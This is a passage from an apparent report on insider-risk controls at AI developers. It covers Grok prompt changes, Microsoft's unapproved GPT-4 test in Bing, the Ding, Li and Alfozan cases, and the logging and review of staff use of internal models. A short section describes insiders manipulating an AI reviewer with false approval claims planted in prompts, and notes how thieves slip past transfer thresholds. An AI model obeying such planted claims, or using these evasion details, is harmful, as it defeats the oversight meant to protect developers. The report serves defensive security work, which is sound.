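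xAI has admitted both changes, but it has offered little evidence for its account of them. It didn't name the person behind the May change or explain how they got around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also points out that xAI didn't disclose what happened to the staff involved. That left room for suspicion that someone senior had ordered it. The missing explanation matters for anyone judging the fix, because an engineer with direct access to the live prompt is a different problem from a reviewer who approves changes without reading them.

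### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

xAI has mostly kept its promise to publish its system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and for the Grok bot on X. It also found that Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their frontier systems.

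But the published prompts haven't always matched the live ones. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and its later explanation attributed the remarks to a prompt that described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for that text in the published history and didn't find it. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, called this "clearly not adequate for the job", and suggested publishing every new prompt there automatically when it goes live.

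A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, though in this case xAI itself was publishing the explanation under Grok's name. If the text was live, people who read the repository to check on Grok two months after the promise were reading the wrong prompt. Publishing the prompt automatically would fix that and give the public a rough version of the comparison xAI should be making internally.

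Outsiders have much less evidence about the other two promises. They can read the prompt in a public repository, but they can't tell from it whether an employee could still change the prompt alone at night. To find out, they would need xAI to let someone try, or to publish the results of its own attempts. The July episode doesn't prove that the new checks failed, since a properly reviewed change can also have terrible results.

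### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

A whole team or a partner company can also deploy a model without approval. OpenAI licensed its models to Microsoft, and the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review them. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021 and that its job is to review frontier models before their "first release or downstream deployment".

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine Bing in India. Fortune (2023) reported that users there ran into the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour months before it made headlines elsewhere. Microsoft did not initially disclose the tests, according to Semafor, and when it discussed them in February 2023 it referred only to earlier models. Users who noticed the strange behaviour couldn't tell which model was behind it.

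Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft never got the safety board's approval (Roose, 2024). He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

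Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI models. After the story appeared, he said Microsoft had found "after more research" that Bing ran a "small flight", or limited trial, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. The NZ Herald carries an early copy of the story with only the denial, so anyone citing the case should check which version they have.

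Microsoft has therefore admitted that the test ran without approval. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing afterwards is still an allegation, although the later approval is consistent with it. In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against the company that GPT-4 had run in India before the board reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

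Shaw's first answer may be the most useful detail for someone designing controls. About a year and a half after the test, Microsoft, despite its size, gave a newspaper the wrong answer about which model it had deployed to users. Perhaps Shaw just asked the wrong people, but a register entry and a log of which model answered each request would have let him check before he spoke.

OpenAI would have had trouble finding the test from its own records, because Bing belonged to Microsoft. A list of products wouldn't have helped much, since Bing was a known product and only some of its results came from the new model. A developer can catch this kind of test only if the partner logs the model version behind each answer and shares that log, or at least a daily count by version, with whoever runs the reconciliation. The developer can make this a condition of handing over an unreleased model.

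The wording of the rule may also have been a problem, because a product team could argue that a small trial isn't a "first release". Microsoft didn't make that argument in its second statement, but the rule would be easier to enforce if it covered any use by people outside the two companies, however few. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) now calls for deeper assessment when one of its most capable models shows early signs of high-risk abilities. That could work well for models the assessors know about, but less well for an early version that a product team has quietly mixed into search results.

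Approval after release is less useful than approval beforehand, because people have already used the model and it may be too late to undo the effects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*) argues that accounts of the chatbot's behaviour ended up in the training data of later models, so even a limited release could have lasting consequences. His argument is speculative, but a company can't withdraw text once it has spread across the internet.

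OpenAI's directors apparently didn't hear about the test from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. It also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned it had approved only one. Both points rest on insiders' accounts. If the directors had been able to consult an approval register themselves, Toner could have checked Altman's claim the same day.

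## Finding transfers of model weights and secrets

A thief can copy a model's weights without changing the approved deployment, so comparing running models with approved ones won't reveal the theft. The company has to detect the copy as it is transferred out. Transfer monitoring, often called data loss prevention, is software that logs, flags or blocks data leaving the company's systems. How well it works depends a lot on what the thief takes, because the weights of a large model fill a disk, while a document explaining how to train one may fit in an email.

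### What transfer monitoring records

A useful log entry gives the account, the device, the file's name, size and fingerprint, the destination, and the time. Companies usually need more than one program to collect all this. Software on a laptop can record which file somebody opened and where they sent it. Software at the edge of the company's network records the destination and the number of bytes, but often can't read the contents because most traffic is encrypted. If an employee changes the settings of a shared folder so that an outside account can open it, both programs may record nothing, and the evidence will be in the file-sharing service's log.

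Fingerprint matching produces the most precise alerts. The software compares the fingerprint of each outgoing file with those of files the company wants to protect, and a match is almost never a false alarm. But editing one sentence of a document changes its fingerprint, so the edited copy no longer matches. A rule that looks for a "confidential" label or the code name of an unreleased model still works on an edited file, provided somebody labelled the file.

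Other alerts don't depend on a file's contents. For example, the software can flag any upload from a work laptop to a personal storage account. It can also compare each person's activity with their past behaviour, so that someone who normally sends out two files a week triggers an alert by sending 200 in an afternoon. But someone who takes four files a day for a year may never trigger it, because the software will come to treat that rate as normal.

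Alerts are also useless if nobody reads them. Suppose a developer's 3,000 employees each send twenty files a day to people outside the company. If the software flags 1% of these transfers, it produces 600 alerts a day. A team that can read only sixty a day will leave nine out of ten unread, possibly including an alert about a real theft.

Blocking is often better than flagging for this reason. If work computers can't upload to personal storage, there are few attempts, and security staff can ask about each one. Employees lose a convenient way to send themselves a payslip or a photo, so the company should offer another. The block has to distinguish between accounts as well as websites, because an employee may have a work account and a personal account with the same storage service.

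### How size protects model weights

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

The table compares this with smaller thefts. It assumes that a design document is 5 megabytes, which is a high estimate for a document with a few diagrams.

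| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a second | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design document | 5 megabytes | Half a second | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 design documents | 5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Weights of a model with 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 11.6 days |

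A developer can protect the weights of its largest models by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025, when it put its ASL-3 standard into effect.

The limit on outbound data need not interfere much with normal work, because text uses little bandwidth. A model that writes fifty words a second to a user sends about 300 bytes a second, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second leaves room for more than 30,000 users at once. A busier service needs a higher limit, which would also let a thief send data out faster. Engineers who move weights to a new data centre need an exception, approved by a second person.

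A limit on transfer speed delays a theft but doesn't prevent it. If a thief starts copying a trillion-parameter model at 6 p.m. on a Friday, at 10 megabytes a second, the copy will be complete by about 10 p.m. on Saturday, so the limit achieves nothing if nobody reads alerts at weekends. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would still need almost nine more days on Monday morning.

The monitoring also has to add up transfers over time. Suppose an alert goes off only when an account sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day. Someone who sends 9 gigabytes a day can copy a terabyte of weights in 112 days without setting it off. A running total for each account, and for each machine that stores weights, would expose this within a week or two.

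Limits on volume can catch someone copying the full weights of a large model, and perhaps a huge collection of training data, but not someone taking design documents, training methods or a small model. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because a 5-megabyte document takes less than nine minutes to transfer even at 0.01 megabytes per second, a limit that would make most online work impossible. To catch that kind of theft, a company has to look at the destinations and contents of transfers and the people involved.

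### Laptops, drives and phones

Network limits don't stop staff from copying weights to a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive that writes 500 megabytes a second can store a terabyte of weights in 33 minutes. Developers should therefore keep weights off laptops and block portable drives on the machines that store them.

On laptops, device-control software can block all external storage or allow only drives the company has issued. It records the drive's serial number, the account, and the files copied, and sends an alert when someone connects an unknown drive or copies a large amount of data to a known one. Researchers who carry data between laboratories or give demonstrations at conferences will need exceptions, which should have an expiry date.

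Companies can also require every device to identify itself before it joins the network, and lock a laptop remotely if something goes wrong. But photographing a screen with a phone leaves no trace in the company's logs. A model with a trillion parameters is too large to copy this way, but someone could photograph twenty pages of a training plan in a couple of minutes. The company's software also can't record what happens to a file after it reaches a personal account or drive.

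### Linwei Ding at Google

Google already had many of these controls when one of its engineers stole AI trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged "certain data transfers", as well as logs of uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Google checked the identity of every device on its network and restricted its most sensitive information to staff whose work related to it. It also compared employees' logins with their entry badges to alert security staff if the same person appeared to be in two places at once.

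The engineer, Linwei Ding, joined in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train and run AI models. His job required access to documents about their chips and systems, so the access restrictions didn't stop him. On 21 May 2022, he began uploading these documents to a personal Google Cloud account. He disguised the files, which helped him avoid immediate detection, and continued until 2 May 2023.

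Accounts of the case give different numbers of files. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) says more than 500, and the 2025 version says more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports the government's figure of 1,255 documents, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

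Whichever figure is right, the volume was small. 1,255 documents over 346 days is fewer than four a day. If each was 5 megabytes, that's about 18 megabytes a day, less than many short phone videos. Ding probably uploaded them in batches, but the full set would total just over 6 gigabytes, so no sensible limit on volume would have caught him.

Meanwhile, a Beijing start-up offered in June 2022 to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

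On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. This time Google noticed, and by 8 December an investigator was asking him about it. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information.

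Six days later, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December. On or about 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Google suspended his network access, locked his laptop, and ran a lookback on his network activity, which is a search of older logs for earlier acts by the same person. The search found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which he had made 587 days earlier.

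Ding's signed statement was false, and he later made another copy. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download happened after 8 December. The files went from a personal account to a personal computer, so monitoring of Google's corporate network would not have recorded the transfer.

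### What Google could have found on 8 December

The lookback succeeded because Google had kept its logs. Google could have run the same search on 8 December, when it already knew that Ding had moved company files to a personal account and had only his explanation for it. That would have revealed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner, before he booked his flight and probably before he downloaded the files. He kept his network access for those three weeks. Companies' investigation procedures need rules for when an alert should lead to a lookback.

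The signed statement was a poor substitute for a search. It relied on the suspect's word, and if Ding had done what it said, he would have destroyed the evidence of what he took. It would have been better to ask him to let investigators see the account before he deleted the files. The statement did make it harder for him to claim later that he had forgotten about a thousand documents.

A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December, which made him appear to be at work in the United States while he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of his former interns. Entrance cameras filmed the scans, but Google's investigators did not review the footage until around 29 December. The scans could also have exposed Ding, because a login from China on the same day as a badge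 scan in California should have set off the location alert. The indictment mentions no such alert, and it is unclear whether he logged in on those days.

The indictment also doesn't explain why Google noticed the December upload but not the earlier ones. The disguise is part of the reason, and poor labelling may be another if Ding's lawyers were right. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that they told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that "no one seemed to know what the system was."

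That is hard to reconcile with the indictment's description of restricted access. Ding's lawyers were arguing that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, and the jury convicted him anyway. But a company can take reasonable measures to protect its secrets and still label them badly. If the labels were as inconsistent as the defence claimed, software that relied on them would have missed some of the documents even if Ding had not disguised them.

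### Ding's conviction, sentence and appeal

In January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

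The judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money off the Chinese government. Ding had already taken the files by then. The theft is still proved, subject to appeal, but descriptions of him as stealing for the Chinese government are out of date.

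On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, although Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. In October, while he was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

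### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

xAI says its own monitoring caught an engineer much faster, but no court appears to have ruled publicly on whether he took anything. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which the company filed in a federal court on 28 August 2025, accuses Xuechen Li of copying its trade secrets. Li was one of its first twenty or so engineers. He helped to train Grok and had access to components across all of the company's technology.

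In July 2025, Li received about $7 million from selling xAI shares. The complaint alleges that on 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled and tried to hide the evidence. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI starting on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate about returning the company's information.

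xAI discovered the alleged theft on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its security software, as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* recounts from the complaint. If its dates are right, the company needed seventeen days to find the copying, where Google had needed 587. It was still ten days too late to ask Li about it before he left, though eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI.

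The complaint also lists xAI's security measures, since the company has to show that it protected its secrets. They include staff training, background checks, encrypted laptop disks, a written security policy and SOC 2 Type II compliance, for which an outside auditor tests whether controls worked over a period. These measures are sensible, but most would do little to stop an engineer from copying files off his own laptop. Disk encryption, for example, protects the files if someone steals the laptop, but the engineer has the password. xAI says it found the copying by reading its logs.

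xAI says Li admitted taking the files, both in a handwritten document and in person, with his lawyer present. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* dates the meetings to 14 and 15 August. A written admission would be strong evidence, but the description of it comes from the company suing him.

Li has publicly responded mostly by raising his legal rights. At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Two weeks later, Li still had not responded to the allegations in court filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Breaks Ground in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025).

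The judge issued the order. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, interprets it as a finding that xAI was likely to succeed with its trade secret claim against Li. Courts make such preliminary findings before either side has presented its full evidence.

xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, and again on 15 June, this time for good. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. Neither ruling cleared Li, because OpenAI was the only defendant. In February, the judge had written that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as heise online's *No plausible claim* reports.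 The suit against Li is separate, and xAI's claims in it remain allegations.

### Checking people who leave

A resignation is a good reason to review someone's transfers before the next routine check. Human resources staff can tell the security team the same day. The team lists what the person has sent outside the company in recent months, where it went, and which drives they used. It then compares this with an earlier period. The warning sign might be a burst of uploads shortly before the resignation, or a single transfer to an account nobody recognises.

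If xAI's dates are correct, a check like this on 28 July could have found the copying three days after it happened. Li worked there for another four days, so the company could have cut off his access and asked him about the files before he left.

Deciding how far back to search is harder. If Google had searched the previous ninety days of Ding's transfers when he resigned on 26 December 2023, it would have found only the upload of 2 December, which it already knew about. The earlier uploads took place between 584 and 238 days before he resigned, so even a search of a full year would have missed the first seven months of them.

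For most employees, searching the last ninety days of transfers is probably enough, because a longer search takes more time and turns up more innocent transfers. The team should search all available logs for the small number of employees who can open weights or the most valuable research, and for anyone who has already set off a serious alert. The company should therefore keep those employees' transfer logs for at least two years.

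The company then has to decide which files a departing employee can still open. Removing access to sensitive files on the day someone resigns is safest, but it prevents a proper handover. If the company treats everyone who resigns like a suspect, people may also start announcing their departure as late as possible. A reasonable compromise is to remove access to weights and unreleased research at once, and keep other access in place until the last day.

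Many companies ask departing employees to sign a certificate that they have returned everything. xAI's certificate is stricter than the statement Ding signed at Google. It requires anyone with company information on a personal system to give xAI a copy, then delete the original, and to let the company check the system on reasonable request. The copy preserves evidence, and the check, if xAI uses it, lets the company verify what the employee certified.

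A certificate is more useful when a reviewer compares it with the transfer log before the departing employee signs. The reviewer can bring the list of transfers to the exit interview and ask about each unusual one. Most will have innocent explanations, such as a tax form or the slides from a public talk. Asking gives an employee who has forgotten about a folder the chance to return it. It also means that anyone hiding a transfer has to invent an explanation, which the reviewer can check.

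Checks on departing employees don't help with someone who steals files and stays. Ding told Google's investigator that he had no plans to leave, and such a check would not have applied to him during the nineteen months between his first upload and his resignation.

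## Finding misuse by people with valid access

Ding's uploads left Google's network, so monitoring software could record them. An employee who asks an internal model for something forbidden may send nothing outside the network. The employee has a genuine login, a company laptop, and permission to use the model. Only the purpose is wrong, and software can't record a purpose unless the company requires employees to state one.

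A reviewer can't always identify misuse from the prompt alone. Suppose a security tester asks a helpful-only model for a way into a mail server that runs old software. The request is part of the tester's job if the server is on this week's test list, but the same prompt is the start of a crime if the server belongs to someone the tester has a grudge against. To tell the difference, the reviewer has to know whose server it is and what the tester was meant to be working on. The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview would have been easier to catch, because they used models outside their assignments and a reviewer would have found this by checking their use against a list of assignments.

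### What to log

For each request to an internal model, the log should record the person, the model version, the stated purpose, the prompt, the output, and any tools the model called.

The company already needs to record who used the AI system and which version they used, so that it can compare use with the approval register. To record the purpose as well, the software can ask the employee to pick a project from the register at the start of each session. Some people will pick the wrong project by mistake, and a few will lie. A lie helps investigators, because someone who chose "payroll software test" and then typed in a former partner's email address will find the mismatch hard to explain.

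Investigators need the model's output to know what the person got. If the model refused, the damage is probably small. If it wrote working attack code, investigators have to find out where the code went. The record of tool use shows what else the model did, such as searching Slack or opening a file. Without that record, the log might show that an employee asked for "background on Thursday's meeting" and received a summary, but not which documents the summary drew on. Internal search tools need the same kind of log for this reason, even though searching seems harmless.

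Text is cheap to store. If 5,000 employees each send 100 requests a day, and each request and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, the company collects 5 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes a year. Because a thief could carry away a year of everyone's unfinished ideas on one portable drive, the log needs at least as much protection as the research it describes.

### Who may read the logs, and for how long

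Software can scan every log entry, but people should see far fewer. A small security team could read only the flagged sessions, with the names hidden until someone decides a session needs explaining. An investigator who wants to open a named employee's full history should need a written reason and the consent of someone outside the security team, such as a company lawyer. Managers shouldn't be able to browse their own team's prompts. The system should also record every time someone reads the log.

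A company deciding how long to keep prompts and outputs has to balance detection against staff privacy. Google would have missed Ding's earliest uploads if it had deleted its logs after six months, but prompts reveal far more about a person than a list of uploads does. A company could reasonably keep a record of who used which model, when, and with which tools for two years. It could delete prompts and outputs after six months, except those from helpful-only and other high-risk models, which it would also keep for two years. After a serious alert, it would stop deleting that person's entries until the investigation ends. Privacy law may require shorter periods in some countries.

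The lapse on Anthropic's feedback platforms shows why the text of messages is worth keeping. The biological-weapons filters had logged nothing there, but the company still had the messages and could have a model read them afterwards. The setting that caused the lapse was meant for internal use, which suggests that some of Anthropic's own staff normally worked without alerts from those filters. The central records that Anthropic plans to build could help make up for the missing alerts.

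### Rules, peers and AI reviewers

The simplest way to search the logs is with fixed rules, such as an alert whenever someone outside the biology team asks a helpful-only model about pathogens. Rules are easy to explain to the person who triggers one. But they detect only what someone anticipated, and staff who know a rule can work around it.

Software can also compare each person with others in the same job. If eleven of twelve product engineers use the internal search tool to find code, and the twelfth mostly asks who is meeting whom, the twelfth stands out. This helps catch misuse that develops slowly, which a comparison with the person's own past can miss. It works badly for unusual jobs, such as that of the company's only expert on nerve agents, because there is no one to compare that person with.

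An AI reviewer can read the prompt, the output and the stated purpose together and judge whether they fit. Unlike a keyword rule, it may notice that thirty innocent-looking questions add up to a plan. In Anthropic's review of its feedback platforms, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged few enough transcripts for people to read, but well over half came from Anthropic's own teams. People whose job is to test dangerous behaviour produce logs that look much like misuse, so an AI reviewer needs to know who is running which tests.

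An insider can also try to fool the reviewer by writing in the prompt that the head of security has approved the request. The reviewer should look up approvals in the register and ignore any claims of approval in the prompt. Security staff can measure how much misuse the reviewer misses by planting invented cases in the log and counting how many it fails to find.

### Why most people who trigger an alert are innocent

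Suppose five of a developer's 5,000 staff misuse their access, and the developer has a test that flags 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else. On average, the test flags 4.5 of the five misusers and about 50 of the other 4,995 people. This gives the security team about 54 names, of which only about one in twelve is a misuser.

Innocent people outnumber misusers by 999 to one, so even a test with a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If there were 50 misusers instead of five, nearly half of the people flagged would be misusers. No company knows how many misusers it has, so none can work out exactly how likely an alert is to be correct.

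Running the test every week makes this worse. If the false alarms fell at random, the test would flag about 2,000 innocent employees at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would set it off repeatedly because of their work, which would reduce the company's workload but be harder on those employees.

A second signal can help a great deal. For example, the first might be prompts that don't match the stated purpose, and the second might be attempts to open files the job doesn't require. The signals are independent if innocent people who set off the first are no more or less likely than other innocent people to set off the second, and the same is true among misusers. The table shows what happens if the team investigates only people who set off both.

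| Signals required | Misusers flagged | Others flagged | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Plus an independent test that is equally good | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Plus a weaker independent test (flags 50% of misusers, 5% of others) | 2.25 | 2.5 | 47% |
| Plus a test that overlaps with the first (flags 90% of the remaining misusers, 30% of the remaining others) | 4.05 | 15 | 21% |

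Tests for misuse often overlap. If two tests both flag work at odd hours, a researcher with a new baby who logs in at 3 a.m. will set off both. Adding a tenth test that overlaps with the others may achieve very little.

Requiring two signals also makes the team miss some misusers, including more than half of the five when it uses the weaker second test. It is better to use the second signal to decide whom to look at first, and to give the remaining people a lighter check, such as messaging them to ask what a session was for.

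### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The prosecution of Abdulrahman Alfozan shows what such signals can look like. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account of his conduct comes from prosecutors and OpenAI.

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He allegedly asked an internal AI productivity tool where outside partners met OpenAI staff, and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the criminal complaint, dates his questions between 17 August and 16 September 2026. He also asked about rooms where the company's leaders met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*.

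Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times story, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. It reports that the engineer repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He allegedly looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, and later for details of the meeting, including related Slack messages.

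OpenAI staff found a small recorder on 30 September during a security sweep, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that it had been installed on or about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the memory card.

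The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it in September. Kikar HaShabbat reports eight occasions, while The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports nearly a dozen. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. On 5 October, it filmed him walking in and checking behind the television. The same day, staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

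A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says footage from 5 October shows the alleged spy planting a recorder. The caption is probably wrong, since staff had found the recorder behind the television five days earlier and, according to the complaint, no camera filmed its installation.

OpenAI credited its own models with helping to identify the employee. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, it said it used them "to understand the device and where it had come from". As Tom's Guide points out, OpenAI hasn't said that AI identified him without human help. It's unclear how much the models contributed beyond what the cameras and the bag would have shown anyway.

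Investigators also found questions about building and hiding a recorder in the chat history of an account linked to Alfozan's wife. Tom's Guide dates the questions from 24 to 30 September. Some mentioned the recorder's MAC address, an identifier for its network hardware. That ties the account to the recorder quite firmly, but prosecutors still have to show who typed the questions.

### Alfozan's defence and the state of the case

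In November, prosecutors alleged much more extensive recording. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said he had AI-generated transcripts of some of the recordings, had apparently uploaded at least some to Dropbox, and had a photo of a confidential document about a partnership on his phone.

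If the dates are right, the recorder behind the television can't have made most of those recordings, because it had been there for only about two days. The sweep found that recorder quickly but came weeks too late for the earlier meetings. OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had wrongly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That may still be true, but the statement doesn't cover conversations or documents about partnerships.

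The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026) quotes his first lawyer, William Pernik, calling the allegations "wholly out of character". Pernik promised to investigate what happened and who was responsible. In a filing on 20 November, the defence argued that he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone. Antena 3 reports that his lawyers said he was too curious but had no worse intent.

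The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*). His trial will start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The judge is Vince Chhabria, who also tried Ding.

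A magistrate judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond in late November, his current lawyer confirmed (*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, The National, 2026). On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

### What OpenAI could have noticed before the sweep

These signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The first questions to the productivity tool came 44 days before the sweep, and OpenAI presumably had them in its logs. But employees often ask where meetings are, and a question about how many people a room holds is not by itself a sign of misuse.

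Some of the questions were more unusual. Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room, so a rule could have flagged anyone else who asked for its schedule. Comparing the questions with those of other product engineers might have picked out the ones about the Saudi ministry. Those could still have had an innocent explanation, because Alfozan was well known in Saudi technology circles and, according to the Financial Times, hosted a round table in September that the Saudi communications minister attended.

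The camera footage was a second, partly independent signal. Many people ask about rooms, but few also turn up repeatedly outside a room they have no right to use. Together, the two signals might have justified searching the room early. But to combine them, OpenAI would have had to identify individual employees on camera and track their movements, which is much more intrusive than reading their work prompts.

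The restriction on booking apparently didn't stop Alfozan from walking in on 5 October. A badge-controlled lock on the door would have been simpler, and it would have kept him out or at least recorded his name.

OpenAI had little chance of seeing the rest. An employer shouldn't read a chatbot account belonging to an employee's wife, and its transfer monitoring wouldn't normally cover a personal computer or a phone's camera. An alert might also have come too late to prevent the recording. The question about the officials' visit on 9 September is among the most revealing, but if prosecutors are right, he may already have been recording by then, and an alert that day would only have shortened it.

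The sweep would have found the recorder whoever had put it there, and it didn't require anyone to guess a colleague's intentions or read an employee's messages. Companies that discuss secrets in meeting rooms should search those rooms often, and at irregular times so that an insider can't remove a device the night before.

### What employees stand to lose

People ask work chatbots about a diagnosis, a divorce, or whether to complain about their boss, and a policy against personal use won't stop them. The company can tell staff clearly what it logs, offer a separate account for personal use that has no access to internal data, and have software review most of the logs. These measures make monitoring less intrusive, but employees still have to trust the company to follow its own rules about who can read which logs.

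Monitoring can also become discriminatory. Pernik told The National that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything". The base-rate calculation supports him, because nearly everyone from any given country is innocent, so flagging people by nationality would mostly mean harassing innocent people. An alert for the word "Saudi" would have much the same effect, since it would catch employees with family in Saudi Arabia. A fairer rule would flag a request only if it would look odd from anyone else in the same job.

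Researchers complain that monitoring can discourage legitimate work. Someone who studies how models help with cyberattacks routinely has to ask alarming questions. If each one leads to an interview with security, the researcher may drop the topic or move to a personal account, where the company can't monitor the work. Registering planned tests in advance prevents many of these false alarms. For the others, a polite message with a same-day answer is usually enough. Some caution will remain, so a developer should occasionally ask its safety researchers whether they have avoided a question because of the monitoring.

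The hardest objection to answer is that management could use the logs against critics. If a newspaper reported that a company had skipped a safety test, an executive looking for the source could check the search log to see which employees had looked up that test the week before. An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing can also look like a thief, because both open documents they don't need for their job.

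The company can forbid such searches, require consent from someone outside management before anyone opens a named person's history, and have internal audit check a sample of past requests. This works only if the person who gives consent can refuse the chief executive without losing their job. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps some employees, but usually only after the company has identified them. A developer that can't arrange independent approval should collect less, perhaps keeping full text only for its most dangerous models.

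### Separate identities for agents

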